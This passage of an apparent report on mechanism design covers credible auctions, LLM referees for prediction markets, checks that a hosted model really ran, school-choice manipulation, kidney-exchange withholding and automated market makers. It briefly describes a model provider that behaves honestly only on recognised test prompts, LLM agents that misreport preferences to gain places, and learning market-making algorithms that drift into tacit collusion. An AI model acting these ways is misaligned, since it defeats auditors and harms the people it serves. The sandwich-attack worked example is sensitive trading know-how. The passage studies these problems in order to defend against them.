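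Where the fine works, the auction is strategy-proof, maximises revenue and takes only two rounds, and the auctioneer cannot profit by cheating without breaking the code. This is consistent with the trilemma because Akbarpour and Li's definition puts no limit on the auctioneer's computing power. *Truthful, Credible, and Optimal Auctions for Matroids via Blockchains and Commitments* (2025) extends the method to sales that can have several winners. In this version, the codes go on a public ledger, and bidders who do not reveal their bids lose a deposit.

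### When the seller has private information

In Akbarpour and Li's model, bidders know the best reserve price, so the seller can't quote them different ones. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) shows that even the first-price auction stops being credible when the best reserve price depends on a cost only the seller knows.

One of their examples, rescaled to round numbers, has two bidders who each value an item at £60 or £120 with equal probability. The seller's cost is either nothing or £42. In the most profitable first-price auction, a seller with no cost sets a reserve of £60 and receives bids of £60 or £100, while a seller with the higher cost sets a reserve of £120. Suppose a seller with no cost approaches the first bidder and gets a bid of £100. If the seller follows the rules, the sale will bring in £100 whatever the second bidder does. But the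 seller can pretend to have the higher cost by telling the second bidder that the reserve is £120. Half the time the second bidder pays £120, and otherwise the seller falls back on the first bidder's £100, for an average of £110. Neither bidder can detect the lie, because an honest seller could have told each of them the same thing.

Banchio and colleagues prove that no static auction can be both optimal and credible in this setting. The ascending auction can still be both, because a seller who knows that one of two bidders will pay £100 does best to let them compete. Publicly announcing the reserve price restores the first-price auction's credibility, unless the seller makes a private deal with a bidder beforehand.

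Digital platforms may be even harder to bind to their own rules. *Very Credible Auction* (Sornwanee, 2026) describes a platform that reads the bids and then makes one bidder a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If there are two bidders and their values are spread evenly from zero, each would usually bid half their value in a first-price auction. A platform that receives a bid of £50 can therefore infer a value of £100 and ask for £99, and the bidder still gains by accepting. The first-price auction protects the winner only if the platform cannot charge more than the bid. This matters because a "bid" can be anything people tell a platform about what they want, including in conversation, and they may not know how the platform will use it.

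Commitment also cannot ensure that a sealed report is true. *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (Lovén, Gujar and colleagues, 2026) extends the trilemma to markets where services share limited capacity, such as network bandwidth. Sealed bids or public announcements keep the operator honest, but a supplier that receives a share of the payments can still profit by understating its capacity.

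They also consider separating the operator from the revenue, so that it has no reason to cheat. This works only if the operator has no ownership stake, which supports applying the stake test strictly. The gains from cheating can be modest, though. In their simulated markets, inventing a bidder raised the operator's revenue by 0.9% to 2.2% of the total value the market created.

### Fixing an LLM judge in advance

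An operator that uses an LLM as referee has many safe deviations. The repair website could add a line to the instructions, swap the model, or run a dispute several times and publish the verdict it likes best. The driver would then receive a reasoned ruling that an honest run could also have produced. Cheating is safer when the LLM is less predictable, because more verdicts have an innocent explanation.

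Prediction markets trade contracts that pay out if a stated event occurs. Someone has to decide whether it occurred, and traders may suspect that person of having a bet on the answer. In *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, published by a16z crypto in January 2026, Stanford political economist Andrew Hall proposes giving the job to an LLM and fixing the details before trading opens. Whoever creates the contract records the exact model version, the exact prompt and the sources the model may consult on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party can quietly rewrite. Traders who dislike the arrangement can stay away. When the contract ends, that model reads the sources and its answer determines who gets paid. Because the details are public from the start, the commitment must be binding but need not be hiding.

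Hall argues that the model needs to be predictable rather than perfect, because traders who know its quirks can allow for them in the price. This argument is more reassuring to a professional trader than to someone placing one bet. Hall also accepts that the model may misread a news article, and that people could plant stories in its sources or, with more effort, corrupt its training data.

The publisher, a16z crypto, has a commercial interest in the idea because it belongs to Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in blockchain companies. Hall works with the firm's research lab and advises blockchain projects. The essay gives no test results but says experiments on accuracy are under way.

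Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles* calculates what such a commitment would be worth. The company is developing a similar system. An LLM, which is wrong with probability *ε*, gives the first answer, and voters can overturn it with a share *α* of the votes. An attacker who wants a false result needs a share *α* to overturn a correct answer, but only 1 − *α* to block the correction of a wrong one. Gensyn measures vulnerability as the larger of (1 − *ε*)(1 − *α*) and *εα*, which are the ease of each attack multiplied by the probability that the LLM's answer creates the opportunity for it.

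If people with money at stake can influence the first answer, the best threshold is a simple majority, and vulnerability is one half. If they cannot, the best threshold is 1 − *ε*, where *ε* is the probability that the first answer is wrong, and vulnerability falls to *ε*(1 − *ε*). For an LLM that is wrong 5% of the time, overturning an answer would take 95% of the votes, and vulnerability would be 4.75%. But when the LLM is wrong, an attacker with little more than 5% of the votes can keep the error in place.

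### Checking that the promised model ran

A blockchain can record which model is supposed to decide, but someone still has to run that model on a server and report its answer. The simplest check is to run the model again and compare the answers. Honest operators often fail this check because an LLM's answers can vary even at a temperature of zero. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that Willison (2025) quotes, traces this variation mainly to changes in how many requests a server processes together, and has released code to address it. An operator that runs its own model could use such code, but the customer of a hosted model depends on what the provider offers. Without such code, a driver who reruns a case and gets the opposite verdict has not proved that the website cheated.

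Researchers have therefore developed checks that tolerate small numerical differences. *DiFR* (2025) replays a provider's output on a trusted copy of the model. Anyone can already use it to spot-check providers of open-source models, and because systematic faults show up in random samples, there is no need to check every answer. *From Models to Services* (2026) reviews several other methods:

- zkLLM produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation was correct without revealing the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). It handles models with up to 13 billion parameters and takes up to 15 minutes per proof.
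- TOPLOC records compact fingerprints of the model's internal calculations, which reveal a change of model or prompt. Like zkLLM, it needs the provider's cooperation.
- Model equality testing compares samples of a provider's answers with samples from the genuine model. A customer can do this alone. With about ten samples per prompt, it typically detected a changed model 77% of the time.

The sampling test needs a copy of the genuine model. If the model is closed, an outsider can only compare its current answers with earlier ones. This may show that something has changed, but not whether the original model was the one promised.

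A dishonest provider may also behave well only when someone is checking. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), which identifies a model from the pattern of its one-word answers, considers a provider that recognises test prompts and sends only those to the genuine model. A repair website could likewise recognise test disputes and follow its rules only for those, so an auditor should check verdicts from real disputes.

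The most ambitious scheme for closed models is *FlashProve-Next* (November 2026). The provider first commits to a configuration, which includes the weights, the rule for choosing words and any hidden prompts. The scheme aims to let anyone with an ordinary computer check that an answer came from that configuration, without revealing the weights. This would expose a website that secretly told its LLM that a driver's complaint was baseless, provided the website had committed to the proper instructions beforehand.

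The operator could still influence a referee's verdict in two ways. The proof allows a small fraction of the generated words to break the rule, and a verdict can depend on one word. In a ruling of 2,000 words, a tolerance of one in a thousand would let the operator change "driver" to "garage". A valid proof for one answer also doesn't show that the operator ran the model only once, so the operator could run it honestly several times and choose among the answers. To prevent this, the rules would have to fix the number of runs and the seeds for the model's random choices, preferably seeds that nobody could know before the evidence was in.

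Verification doesn't help if the model is no longer available. Companies regularly withdraw older hosted models, so a contract about an election three years away may outlast the model meant to settle it. Naming "the provider's latest model" as a replacement would hand part of the decision back to the provider. A model with downloadable weights is safer because the parties can keep copies, though it may be less capable than the best closed models. Having a copy also makes it easier for a garage to rehearse its case in private.

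### Evidence that nobody has fixed

Even a verified run of the right model can give the wrong answer if the evidence is bad. Gensyn's calculation assumes that the LLM's answer does not depend on who has bet on what, but a trader with a large bet can tamper with the evidence the LLM uses. Gensyn treats this as a separate problem and gives the example of a market on the temperature in Paris that relied on a single airport sensor, which someone may have heated to win a bet.

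The sources can change even if the operator names them in advance. A news site may correct an article, and a web search may return different pages from one day to the next. The operator could save a copy of every page at a stated time and publish a hash of the whole collection. Anyone could then rerun the model on the saved pages and check whether they had been changed.

The repair website could do this for each dispute by giving both sides a code computed from the complete file before the LLM reads it. The website could not then remove the driver's phone records without both sides being able to detect it. But the code would not reveal that the garage had uploaded a photo of a seized caliper from another car, because it can only show whether the file has changed.

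## Manipulation by false preferences in school choice and kidney exchange

An operator that strictly follows its announced rule still depends on what the parties tell it. A repair website can check a garage's claim against phone records, but no record shows which school a family likes best. Since an allocator that asks for preferences can't catch people who lie about them, its only option is to choose a mechanism under which lying doesn't get them a better result.

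### One set of students, two mechanisms

Suppose schools A, B and C have one seat each. Students 1 and 2 prefer A, then B, then C. Student 3 prefers B, then A, then C. School A's priority order is 1, 2, 3, and B's is 2, 3, 1. C's order doesn't matter, because only one student ever applies there. Fixed rules about siblings, distance and lottery numbers determine the priorities, so the schools make no choices of their own.

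Under the Boston mechanism, also called immediate acceptance, every acceptance is final. If all three students are honest, it works like this:

1. Students 1 and 2 apply to A, and student 3 applies to B. A accepts student 1 and rejects student 2. B accepts student 3.
2. Student 2's second choice is B, which is already full, even though student 2 has higher priority there than student 3.
3. Student 2 gets C.

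Now suppose student 2 lists B first:

1. Student 1 applies to A and gets it. Students 2 and 3 apply to B, which accepts student 2 and rejects student 3.
2. Student 3's second choice is A, which is full.
3. Student 3 gets C.

By lying, student 2 has moved from a last choice to a second choice, at student 3's expense.

Under deferred acceptance, which Gale and Shapley published in 1962, every acceptance is provisional until the end. If all three students are honest, there are four rounds:

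1. Students 1 and 2 apply to A, and student 3 applies to B. A holds student 1 and rejects student 2. B holds student 3.
2. Student 2 applies to B. B now holds student 2, who has higher priority, and rejects student 3.
3. Student 3 applies to A, which keeps student 1 and rejects student 3.
4. Student 3 applies to C and gets it. Everyone now has a seat, so the provisional places become final.

Student 2 gets B by telling the truth. No false list would get student 2 into A, because student 1 has top priority there and lists it first. Student 3 can't do better by lying either, because student 1 has higher priority at A and student 2 has higher priority at B.

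The mechanism is strategy-proof for students whatever their preferences and the schools' priorities. Seats are provisional, and a later applicant with higher priority can still take one, so student 2 loses nothing at B by trying A first. But this holds only if families can list as many schools as they like. If a district caps the list at five, a family whose five favourites are all popular has a reason to replace one of them with a safer school.

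### What deferred acceptance gives up

Deferred acceptance also rules out justified envy, which arises when a student prefers another school to their own and that school has admitted someone with lower priority there. Of all the assignments without justified envy, it finds the one that every student likes at least as much as any other. But sometimes an assignment with some justified envy would be better for several students and worse for none.

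For example, if A's priority order changes to 3, 1, 2 and everything else stays the same, A first holds student 1 and rejects student 2, who then displaces student 3 at B. Student 3 displaces student 1 at A, and student 1 is rejected at B and ends up at C. Student 3 now has A and student 2 has B, and each would rather have the other's seat. Deferred acceptance doesn't allow the swap because student 1 outranks student 2 at A and would have justified envy, even though student 1 gets C either way.

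A mechanism called top trading cycles would make the swap. Each student points to their favourite school, and each school points to the student with the highest priority there. Student 3 points to B, B to student 2, student 2 to A, and A to student 3. Each student in such a loop gets the school they point to and leaves, and the remaining students repeat the process. This mechanism is strategy-proof and never leaves students wanting to swap schools, but it lets them trade priorities at another student's expense.

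The loss from deferred acceptance can be modest. In New York City's high school match, about 5% of students could have had a school they ranked higher, according to an earlier study that Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) cite in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*

### Why Boston changed its system

Boston's school committee voted in July 2005 to replace its old mechanism with deferred acceptance. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues (2006), economists who advised the district, set out the evidence in *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism*.

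Under the old system, it was pointless to rank a very popular school second, because families who ranked it first would fill it. A parents' group in the city's West Zone therefore advised members who listed a popular school first to choose a less popular one as a "safe" second choice. The district's own guide suggested that parents consider less popular schools if they wanted a better chance of their "first choice". The Lyndon, a sought-after elementary school, had 50 places, and 151 families ranked it first while only 45 ranked it second.

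Many other parents didn't know. The Timilty, a middle school that took pupils from the whole city, had 263 places. It was the first choice of 618 students and the second choice of another 536, who had no chance of getting in. Of the 15,135 students in the main analysis, 19% listed two schools that each had more first-choice applicants than seats. About 27% of these students, or 782, ended up with no assignment. At least 63 of them would have got a school on their list if they had deleted their second choice. The figure of 63 is small because Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues counted only a mistake they could identify without knowing what families really wanted.

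The district reported that 77% to 86% of students, depending on the grade, got their stated first choice, but those figures included families that had given up on their favourite and listed a safe school first. Superintendent Payzant told the committee that a strategy-proof mechanism "levels the playing field" for parents who don't strategise, or do it badly. A community task force had earlier recommended top trading cycles, but Payzant objected that a priority based on a sibling's school shouldn't be tradable.

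Pathak and Sönmez formalize this argument in *Leveling the Playing Field*. They model a Boston-style system in which some students report honestly and others choose their best response. The honest students in effect lose priority to the strategic ones. In the equilibrium that is best for students, every strategic student does at least as well as under deferred acceptance, so skilled families could lose from the reform.

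Not all honest families gain from it, however. In the first example above, honest student 3 gets B under the Boston mechanism but only C under deferred acceptance. In *Playing on a Level Field*, Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm (2020) show that when many students share the same priority, large numbers of honest and strategic students can prefer either mechanism. The better argument for strategy-proofness is that a child's school shouldn't depend on whether the parents know how to rank schools strategically.

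An AI allocator that tries to please people could easily recreate the incentive to misreport preferences. The Boston mechanism is equivalent to deferred acceptance in which each school puts everyone who ranked it first ahead of everyone who ranked it second, and so on. On the lists that Boston families submitted under the old system, this change raised the share of elementary pupils who got their stated first choice from 73.7% to 77.9%. An AI that aimed to maximise this share would therefore favour the manipulable Boston mechanism. If its developers trained it on those lists, it would also learn which schools families thought they could get, which may differ from the schools they wanted.

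### Lying when the truth is best

People often misreport their preferences even when honesty is their best strategy. In a review of laboratory experiments cited by Hoshino and colleagues, between 30% and 70% of participants reported truthfully under deferred acceptance. Misreporting also occurs when the stakes are higher, as in the system that assigns new US doctors to hospitals, which uses a version of deferred acceptance. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) cites Rees-Jones's 2018 finding that a significant minority of applicants in that system submitted rankings at odds with their apparent preferences.

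Some people don't see that honesty is safe, and others don't trust the system. Distrust can be reasonable if the operator could secretly break its own rule. But acting on that distrust can leave a student worse off. If student 2 assumes that A and B are out of reach and lists C first, student 2 gets C but would have gotten B with an honest list.

In 2017 the economist Shengwu Li proposed a stricter standard. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if, whenever a party could depart from the honest strategy, the worst possible result of staying honest is at least as good as the best possible result of departing. The ascending auction meets this standard. While the price is below what the item is worth to a bidder, the worst result of staying in is to gain nothing, which is also the result of dropping out, so the bidder can decide to stay in without thinking about anyone else's plans.

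Deferred acceptance with submitted lists fails the test. Student 3's honest list starts with B and at worst leads to C. A false list that starts with A could at best lead to A, which student 3 prefers to C, so student 3 can't see at a glance that honesty is safe. Student 3 would have to work out that whenever the false list leads to A, the honest one would lead to A or B.

Some school systems can solve this by asking questions one at a time. The allocator finds a student with top priority at a school, asks whether that school is their favourite of those left, and assigns them to it at once if they say yes. In the first example, student 1 says yes to A, student 2 then says yes to B, and student 3 gets C. But suppose student 1 preferred B and student 2 preferred A. Both would say no, and the allocator couldn't simply give each the school they want, because student 3 outranks student 1 at B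 and may want it too.

Ashlagi and Gonczarowski proved in 2018 that deferred acceptance has no obviously strategy-proof version for arbitrary priorities, although it does have one if the priorities contain no cycle. This example has a cycle, because student 1 outranks student 2 and student 2 outranks student 3 at A, while student 3 outranks student 1 at B. A district that gives siblings and neighbours priority at each school will probably have many cycles, so it may have to rely on explaining the rule well.

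### LLMs that fill in the list

Families may soon let an LLM rank schools for them, and it could make better use of a strategy-proof mechanism than people do. Hoshino and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in markets with five applicants and five places. An LLM acted for each applicant and knew everyone's preferences and priorities. In two markets taken from an experiment with people, the LLMs reported preferences honestly 95% of the time under deferred acceptance, compared with about 55% for the human participants.

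The LLMs were much less honest under the Boston mechanism, and those that misreported often got a better place than they would have if everyone had been honest. So a family that asks a capable LLM for help in a Boston-style system may get the kind of advice the West Zone parents gave one another. The gap between skilled and unskilled families might shrink if everybody used such an adviser, but if only some did, honest families without one would face more skilled competitors. Real families know far less about their rivals than these LLMs did, so the manipulation would be harder in practice.

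A strategy-proof rule wasn't always enough to make the LLMs report their preferences truthfully. Under top trading cycles, Gemini's truth-telling rates were mostly between 70% and 90%. GPT-5.2 misreported more when the experiment described a job market instead of school choice, under the same rules. An operator should therefore test how it describes the market as well as the mechanism itself.

Zhu and colleagues show how much a prompt's wording can affect the way models rank schools. They chose older models that still make mistakes: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B. Each model ranked four schools under deferred acceptance, and on average the models put 4.2% of school pairs in the wrong order. A short note explaining that "rejections only redirect, never eliminate" cut this to 0.2%, and a description of the possible outcomes as a tree cut it to 1.7%. Prompts that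 told the models to plan through the rounds or consider what other students believed made their choices worse overall.

The same researchers also tried the one-question-at-a-time version, which they believe nobody had tested on people or LLMs. Two of the models made no mistakes, while Gemma erred in 1.4% of its decisions and Claude in 8.2%. These rates aren't comparable with the errors in full rankings, so they don't show whether the simpler format helped. The auction results are clearer. For items worth up to $49, Gemma bid on average $5.30 below its true value in a sealed second-price auction but dropped out only $0.30 too early in an ascending one. More capable models were already close to truthful, which suggests simple formats now matter more for people than for the strongest LLMs.

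### Hospitals that keep their easiest patients

In kidney exchange, a useful lie usually involves hiding a patient or a donor. For example, a patient with several willing donors might conceal one to try to change which exchange the software picks. *Kidney Exchange with Dual Donors* (2026) calls a mechanism weakly truthful if no patient who would otherwise go without a kidney can get one by hiding a donor.

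One way to achieve this is to maximise the number of patients who get a kidney and break ties with a fixed priority list of patients. Donors give only if their own patient receives a kidney, so the chosen set of transplants uses no donor whose patient missed out. Hiding such a donor leaves that set available and adds no new options, so the exchange chooses it again.

Hospitals are harder to deal with because they care about several patients and can arrange swaps themselves. Suppose a hospital has two patient-donor pairs, a1 and a2, that can swap with each other. Pair a2 can also swap with b, a pair at another hospital. If the first hospital submits both pairs, the exchange could choose either swap, since each gives two transplants, but a swap between a2 and b would leave the patient in a1 without a kidney. The hospital can avoid that risk by arranging the swap between a1 and a2 itself.

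Suppose there is also an outside pair, c, that can swap with a1. The exchange could have matched a1 with c and a2 with b, for four transplants. The hospital's internal swap produces two, and the patients in b and c get no transplant. This can happen even if nobody at the hospital is selfish or careless, because the staff may not know that c exists.

Ashlagi and Roth (2014), in *Free riding and participation in large scale, multi-hospital kidney exchange*, report that hospitals were already enrolling hard-to-match pairs and withholding easy-to-match ones. Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues (2019) measured the harm in *Market Failure in Kidney Exchange*, using records of every US kidney transplant from 2008 to 2014, and found that about 62% of exchange transplants took place within a single hospital, outside the three largest national exchanges.

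Many of these swaps used valuable donors badly. Type O patients need type O donors, so an exchange should normally save those donors for them. At the National Kidney Registry, the largest exchange, 6.5% of type O donors gave to patients with another blood type. In single-hospital swaps outside the big exchanges, 22.8% did. Very few of those patients had immune systems that would have made another donor hard to find.

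The exchanges' rules encourage hospitals to arrange swaps themselves. Suppose a hospital has two pairs, each with a type A patient and a type O donor. Such pairs have about an 80% chance of a match through the exchange, so the hospital can expect 1.6 transplants if it submits both, but gets two if it swaps them itself. In a simplified model, submitting both would add four transplants to the exchange, because each type O donor also allows a match for a type O patient whose own donor is type A. Using real data, Agarwal and colleagues estimate the gain at just under three, which is still more than the two from an internal swap. Other patients therefore miss out on transplants when a hospital does its best for its own.

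In total, they estimate that fragmentation prevented about 240 to 500 transplants a year, equivalent to 30% to 63% of the roughly 800 exchange transplants. Strategic withholding explains only part of this. Only 41% of hospitals doing exchanges used the National Kidney Registry, and small hospitals were the least likely to, although they have the fewest chances to match patients internally. Fees and paperwork seem to put them off. The registry charged about $10,000 a year plus $4,000 per transplant, which is little compared with the estimated $1.1 million value of a transplant to society but matters to a hospital that earns far less from the operation.

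Better matching software alone wouldn't solve this. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (2026) makes the broader argument stated in its title and cites kidney exchange as a precedent. A policy that learns from past submissions is trained only on the pairs that hospitals chose to submit, and hospitals may submit different pairs once the policy changes.

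### Giving hospitals a reason to share

An obvious remedy is to promise each hospital at least as many transplants as it could arrange alone, but this can conflict with maximising the total. Suppose a hospital can match three of its pairs in an internal cycle. Two of them could instead join separate three-way cycles, each with two outside pairs, while the third has no other match. The exchange could then arrange six transplants, but only two would go to the hospital's own patients. If the exchange gave the hospital its three, the total would fall to three. *Complexity and Manipulation of International Kidney Exchange Programmes with Country-Specific Parameters* (2025) similarly proves that when countries pool their patients, no mechanism can always achieve the maximum number of transplants and give every country at least as many as it could arrange alone.

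Such conflicts become rare as the pool grows, because the third pair will probably find another match. Ashlagi and Roth show that in almost every large pool, making the promise reduces the number of transplants only slightly, whereas failing to make it reduces the number by a lot.

Even with this promise, a hospital may still gain by hiding pairs. *The NTU Partitioned Matching Game for International Kidney Exchange Programs* (2024) describes a randomised mechanism that keeps the promise, ensures hospitals can't gain by hiding pairs, and always achieves at least half the maximum number of transplants. It also cites a proof that no such mechanism can guarantee more than seven-eighths of that maximum.

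It would be unwise to rely on manipulation being too complicated for hospitals, because a hospital can simply match everyone it can on its own and submit the rest. Working out exactly which pairs to hide is extremely hard in the worst case when cycles can include three or more pairs, according to the survey *Operational research approaches and mathematical models for kidney exchange* (2025). A hospital may also submit everyone and then refuse the exchange it is offered, so the survey covers "rejection-proof" mechanisms, under which refusing never gets a hospital more transplants.

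Agarwal and colleagues recommend rewarding hospitals for what they contribute. A hospital would lose a point whenever one of its patients received a kidney, and earn points when the exchange used one of its pairs or donors. The points earned would depend on how many extra transplants that type of pair or donor makes possible. For example, an easy-to-match pair with a type O donor would earn more than a pair with a type O patient and a type A donor, which adds almost no transplants. The exchange would award points only after a transplant, because points for submissions alone would encourage hospitals to register pairs that did not intend to take part.

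A hospital would use its points to get transplants for its hard-to-match patients. This conflicts with neutrality. If Ben and Bea have equal claims to a kidney, the one whose hospital has more points would get it, although neither had any say in what their hospitals submitted. The rule may still be worth adopting because it should produce more transplants overall, but the exchange should tell patients that their hospital's record can count for or against them.

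Points would correct the exchange's rewards but not the fees and paperwork. Agarwal and colleagues estimate, under a range of assumptions about how strongly hospitals respond, that badly designed rewards prevent at most about 120 transplants a year, half of their lowest estimate of the total loss. They therefore also recommend that Medicare and private insurers subsidise participation.

The alternative is to make participation compulsory, as the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Canada do. A mandate could recover most of the lost transplants if every hospital complied, and the US wouldn't have to merge its exchanges into one, since two or three large ones would do nearly as well. But hospitals could disguise internal swaps as ordinary donations, or stop recruiting pairs. In one of Agarwal and colleagues' examples, a hospital values each transplant at $50,000 and can match 30% of its pairs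 itself, while the national exchange can match 50%. Without a mandate, the hospital submits its pairs only if doing so costs less than $10,000 per pair. A ban on internal swaps raises that limit to $25,000. If submitting costs more than that, the hospital stops doing exchanges, and the patients it would have matched itself lose their transplants.

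## Automated market makers and the traders who exploit them

People in a market report what they think by buying and selling, so a misleading report costs them money, whereas a family can put a false list of schools on a form for free. Traders can still exploit a market maker, especially one that uses a fixed formula, because anyone who knows the formula can calculate in advance how a trade will move the price.

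### A formula that takes bets

Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens. In a small market, someone who wants to buy the contract may find nobody willing to sell. The economist Robin Hanson solved this problem with the logarithmic market scoring rule, a formula that always offers a price. Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Markets*, credit Hanson with the rule, and credit Chen and Pennock (2007) with the formal link between such rules and automated market makers that use a cost function. The cost function is:

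*C*(*q*) = *b* · ln(∑ exp(*q*ᵢ / *b*)), summed over every outcome *i*

Here *q*ᵢ is the number of shares in outcome *i* that traders hold, and *b* is a number the operator chooses. A trader pays the difference between *C* after the trade and *C* before it.

In a market with two outcomes, yes and no, where *b* is 100 and nobody has bought anything yet, *C* starts at 100 × ln 2, or 69.3. If a trader buys 50 yes shares, *C* rises to 97.4, so the shares cost about $28.10, or 56 cents each. The price of yes is the cost per share of a very small further purchase. It equals exp(*q*ᵢ / *b*) for yes divided by the sum of that term over all outcomes, and the trader's purchase raises it from 0.50 to 0.62. The prices of yes and no always add up to 1, so people can read them as probabilities.

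The rule rewards honesty in someone who trades only once. A trader who thinks yes has a 70% chance does best by buying until the price reaches 0.70. That takes about 85 shares, which cost $51 and pay $59 on average if the trader is right about the odds. Any further share would cost more than the 70 cents the trader expects it to pay on average. A trader who plans to trade again may do better by misleading others first and profiting from their mistake later.

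The market maker can lose money, but only up to a limit. Suppose traders buy 1,000 yes shares and the event happens. They pay about $930.70 and collect $1,000, so the market maker loses about $69.30. If the prices start equal, its loss never exceeds *b* × ln *n*, where *n* is the number of outcomes, however many shares traders buy. The operator can treat this limit as a budget for finding out what traders know.

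The choice of *b* sets the size of that budget and how far a given trade moves the price.

| *b* | Cost of the first 50 shares | Price afterwards | Most the market maker can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $43.1 | 0.99 | $6.9 |
| 100 | $28.1 | 0.62 | $69.3 |
| 1,000 | $25.3 | 0.51 | $693.1 |

When *b* is 10, one modest bet makes the event look nearly certain. Raising *b* to 1,000 means the same bet barely moves the price, but the operator risks a hundred times as much money.

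Hossain and colleagues propose changing *b* while the market is open. Traders could submit evidence as well as bets, and *b* would fall as the overall quality of the evidence rose. Each bet would therefore move the price only slightly at first, and more as evidence accumulated. Their main example is a market on which of two LLMs is better at some task, where the evidence consists of test questions with answers. They prove that the operator's loss stays bounded and that the reward for evidence is proportional to how uncertain the market still is, but they offer no evidence from real traders. Two of the four authors work at Gensyn, the company developing AI systems to settle prediction markets.

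A lower *b* also makes it cheaper for a trader with no information to move the price. Pushing it from 0.50 to 0.73 costs $62 when *b* is 100 and $31 when *b* is 50. Someone who wanted to distort the forecast would therefore have a reason to submit worthless evidence first, to lower *b*. Hossain and colleagues propose having an LLM check each submission and letting traders stake money to dispute its decision, so the pricing formula's resistance to this manipulation would depend on how well those checks work.

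### A pool of tokens and dollars

Cryptocurrency exchanges such as Uniswap use a simpler formula. Investors put two assets into a shared pool, and anyone can swap one asset for the other as long as the product of the two amounts stays the same. Ferreira and Parkes (2023), in *Credible Decentralized Exchange Design via Verifiable Sequencing Rules*, write this constant-product rule as:

(*X*₁ − *q*) · (*X*₂ + *p*) = *X*₁ · *X*₂

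*X*₁ and *X*₂ are the amounts in the pool, *q* is what the trader takes out of the first, and *p* is what the trader pays into the second.

Suppose the pool charges no fees and holds 1,000 tokens and $1,000, so the product is 1,000,000. A buyer adds $100, bringing the dollars to 1,100. To keep the product constant, the pool must hold 1,000,000 / 1,100 = 909.1 tokens, so the buyer gets 90.9. The buyer pays $1.10 per token on average, although the price started at $1, because the price rises with each token bought.

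A blockchain handles trades in batches called blocks. Whoever assembles a block decides which waiting trades go into it and in what order. Ferreira and Parkes call this person a miner, although some blockchains use another name. A miner who sees the buyer's order can surround it with two trades, in what people call a sandwich attack:

1. The miner spends $100 and gets 90.9 tokens.
2. The buyer's $100 now fetches only 75.8 tokens, at $1.32 each.
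3. The miner sells the 90.9 tokens back to the pool for $118.

The miner makes $18 without risk, because nobody else can trade between the steps. The buyer ends up with 15 fewer tokens.

The formula meets several of the requirements for an institutional role. It is neutral in that it quotes the same price to whoever trades next. It is public, and it binds the operator because the exchange's code carries out each trade automatically. The attack succeeds because the miner can rely on all this and calculate the $118 before spending anything. What each trader gets depends on their place in the queue, so control over the queue is worth money. The same is true of the logarithmic rule. In the market with *b* at 100, an attacker who buys 50 yes shares just before someone else's order for 50 pays $28.1 and can sell them for $33.9 after that order goes through.

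When Ferreira and Parkes wrote their paper, a service called Flashbots ran auctions in which miners sold the right to insert such trades. Conventional financial markets have long regulated against this kind of front-running, but such rules are hard to enforce against anonymous miners.

Fees help a little. If the exchange charged 1% on every trade, the miner's profit in the example would fall from $18 to about $16. Attacking someone who was spending only $10 would no longer be profitable, but large orders would remain attractive targets.

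The buyer can also set a limit, such as refusing to accept fewer than 85 tokens. The miner then spends about $36 instead of $100, leaves the buyer with exactly 85 tokens and still makes about $7. A stricter limit reduces how much the miner can steal. But ordinary trading could then move the price enough to make the order fail, and the buyer would still have to pay the blockchain's processing fee.

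### Rules for the order of trades

Ferreira and Parkes leave the pricing formula alone and restrict the miner instead. Under a verifiable sequencing rule, the miner still chooses which trades go into a block but has to arrange them in an order that anyone can check afterwards. Their version compares the current price with the price at the start of the block:

- If the price is higher than at the start, the next trade must be a sale.
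- If it is lower, the next trade must be a purchase.
- If only purchases or only sales remain, the miner can put them in any order.

This rule stops the attack in the example. The miner's first purchase raises the price, so the next trade must be a sale. The only sale in the block is the miner's own, and it returns exactly the $100 the miner spent. The buyer then gets the full 90.9 tokens. The public record shows whether a miner has broken the rule, so others can fine that miner or stop dealing with them.

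Ferreira and Parkes prove that every trade in a block either gets at least as good a price as it would have got alone in the block, or the miner gains nothing by including it. The second condition is necessary because two honest people may want to buy at the same time, and the one who goes second has to pay more because of competition, not manipulation.

They also prove that no ordering rule can always prevent a miner from making a risk-free profit. Suppose one user wants to sell 100 tokens to the pool and another wants to spend $100 on tokens. If the seller goes first and the miner stays out, the buyer gets 109 tokens because the sale has lowered the price. But the rule only requires that a purchase follow the sale, and the miner can make that purchase. The miner spends $50 on tokens, the buyer's $100 then buys 98.4 tokens and lifts the price above its starting level, and the miner sells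 its tokens for $60.6. Every trade follows the rule, and the guarantee holds because the buyer still gets more than the 90.9 tokens a lone order would have bought. But about ten tokens' worth of the buyer's benefit has gone to the miner.

The rule also doesn't protect a user whose order the miner leaves out. It assumes that miners don't plan across several blocks, because a miner who controlled two in a row could buy in the first and sell in the second. Ferreira and Parkes think this assumption is reasonable where the blockchain picks miners unpredictably from a large population.

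The alternatives also have drawbacks. An exchange could collect orders and execute them all at one price, which would make the queue irrelevant, but on a blockchain this adds delay and computation. Users can also send orders privately to a service that promises not to exploit them, but like bidders who deal with an auctioneer by telephone, they cannot check whether it keeps the promise.

### Market makers that learn

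Professional market makers adjust their prices constantly, and many use algorithms to do it. They earn money from the spread, the gap between the price at which they sell and the lower price at which they buy. An algorithm trained with reinforcement learning tries different spreads and gradually favours those that have earned more. Customers could get worse prices if several such algorithms learn to keep their spreads wide without any agreement between their owners, which economists call tacit collusion.

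Cont and Xiong (2023), in *Dynamics of market making algorithms in dealer markets*, simulated this situation. Each dealer's algorithm learned separately through deep reinforcement learning, with only partial information about the market. The study compared the resulting spreads with theoretical competitive and collusive benchmarks. Under the competitive benchmark, no dealer could gain by changing only its own quotes, while under the collusive one, no dealer could earn more unless another earned less. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) summarises the study's finding that the algorithms settled on spreads strictly above the competitive level.

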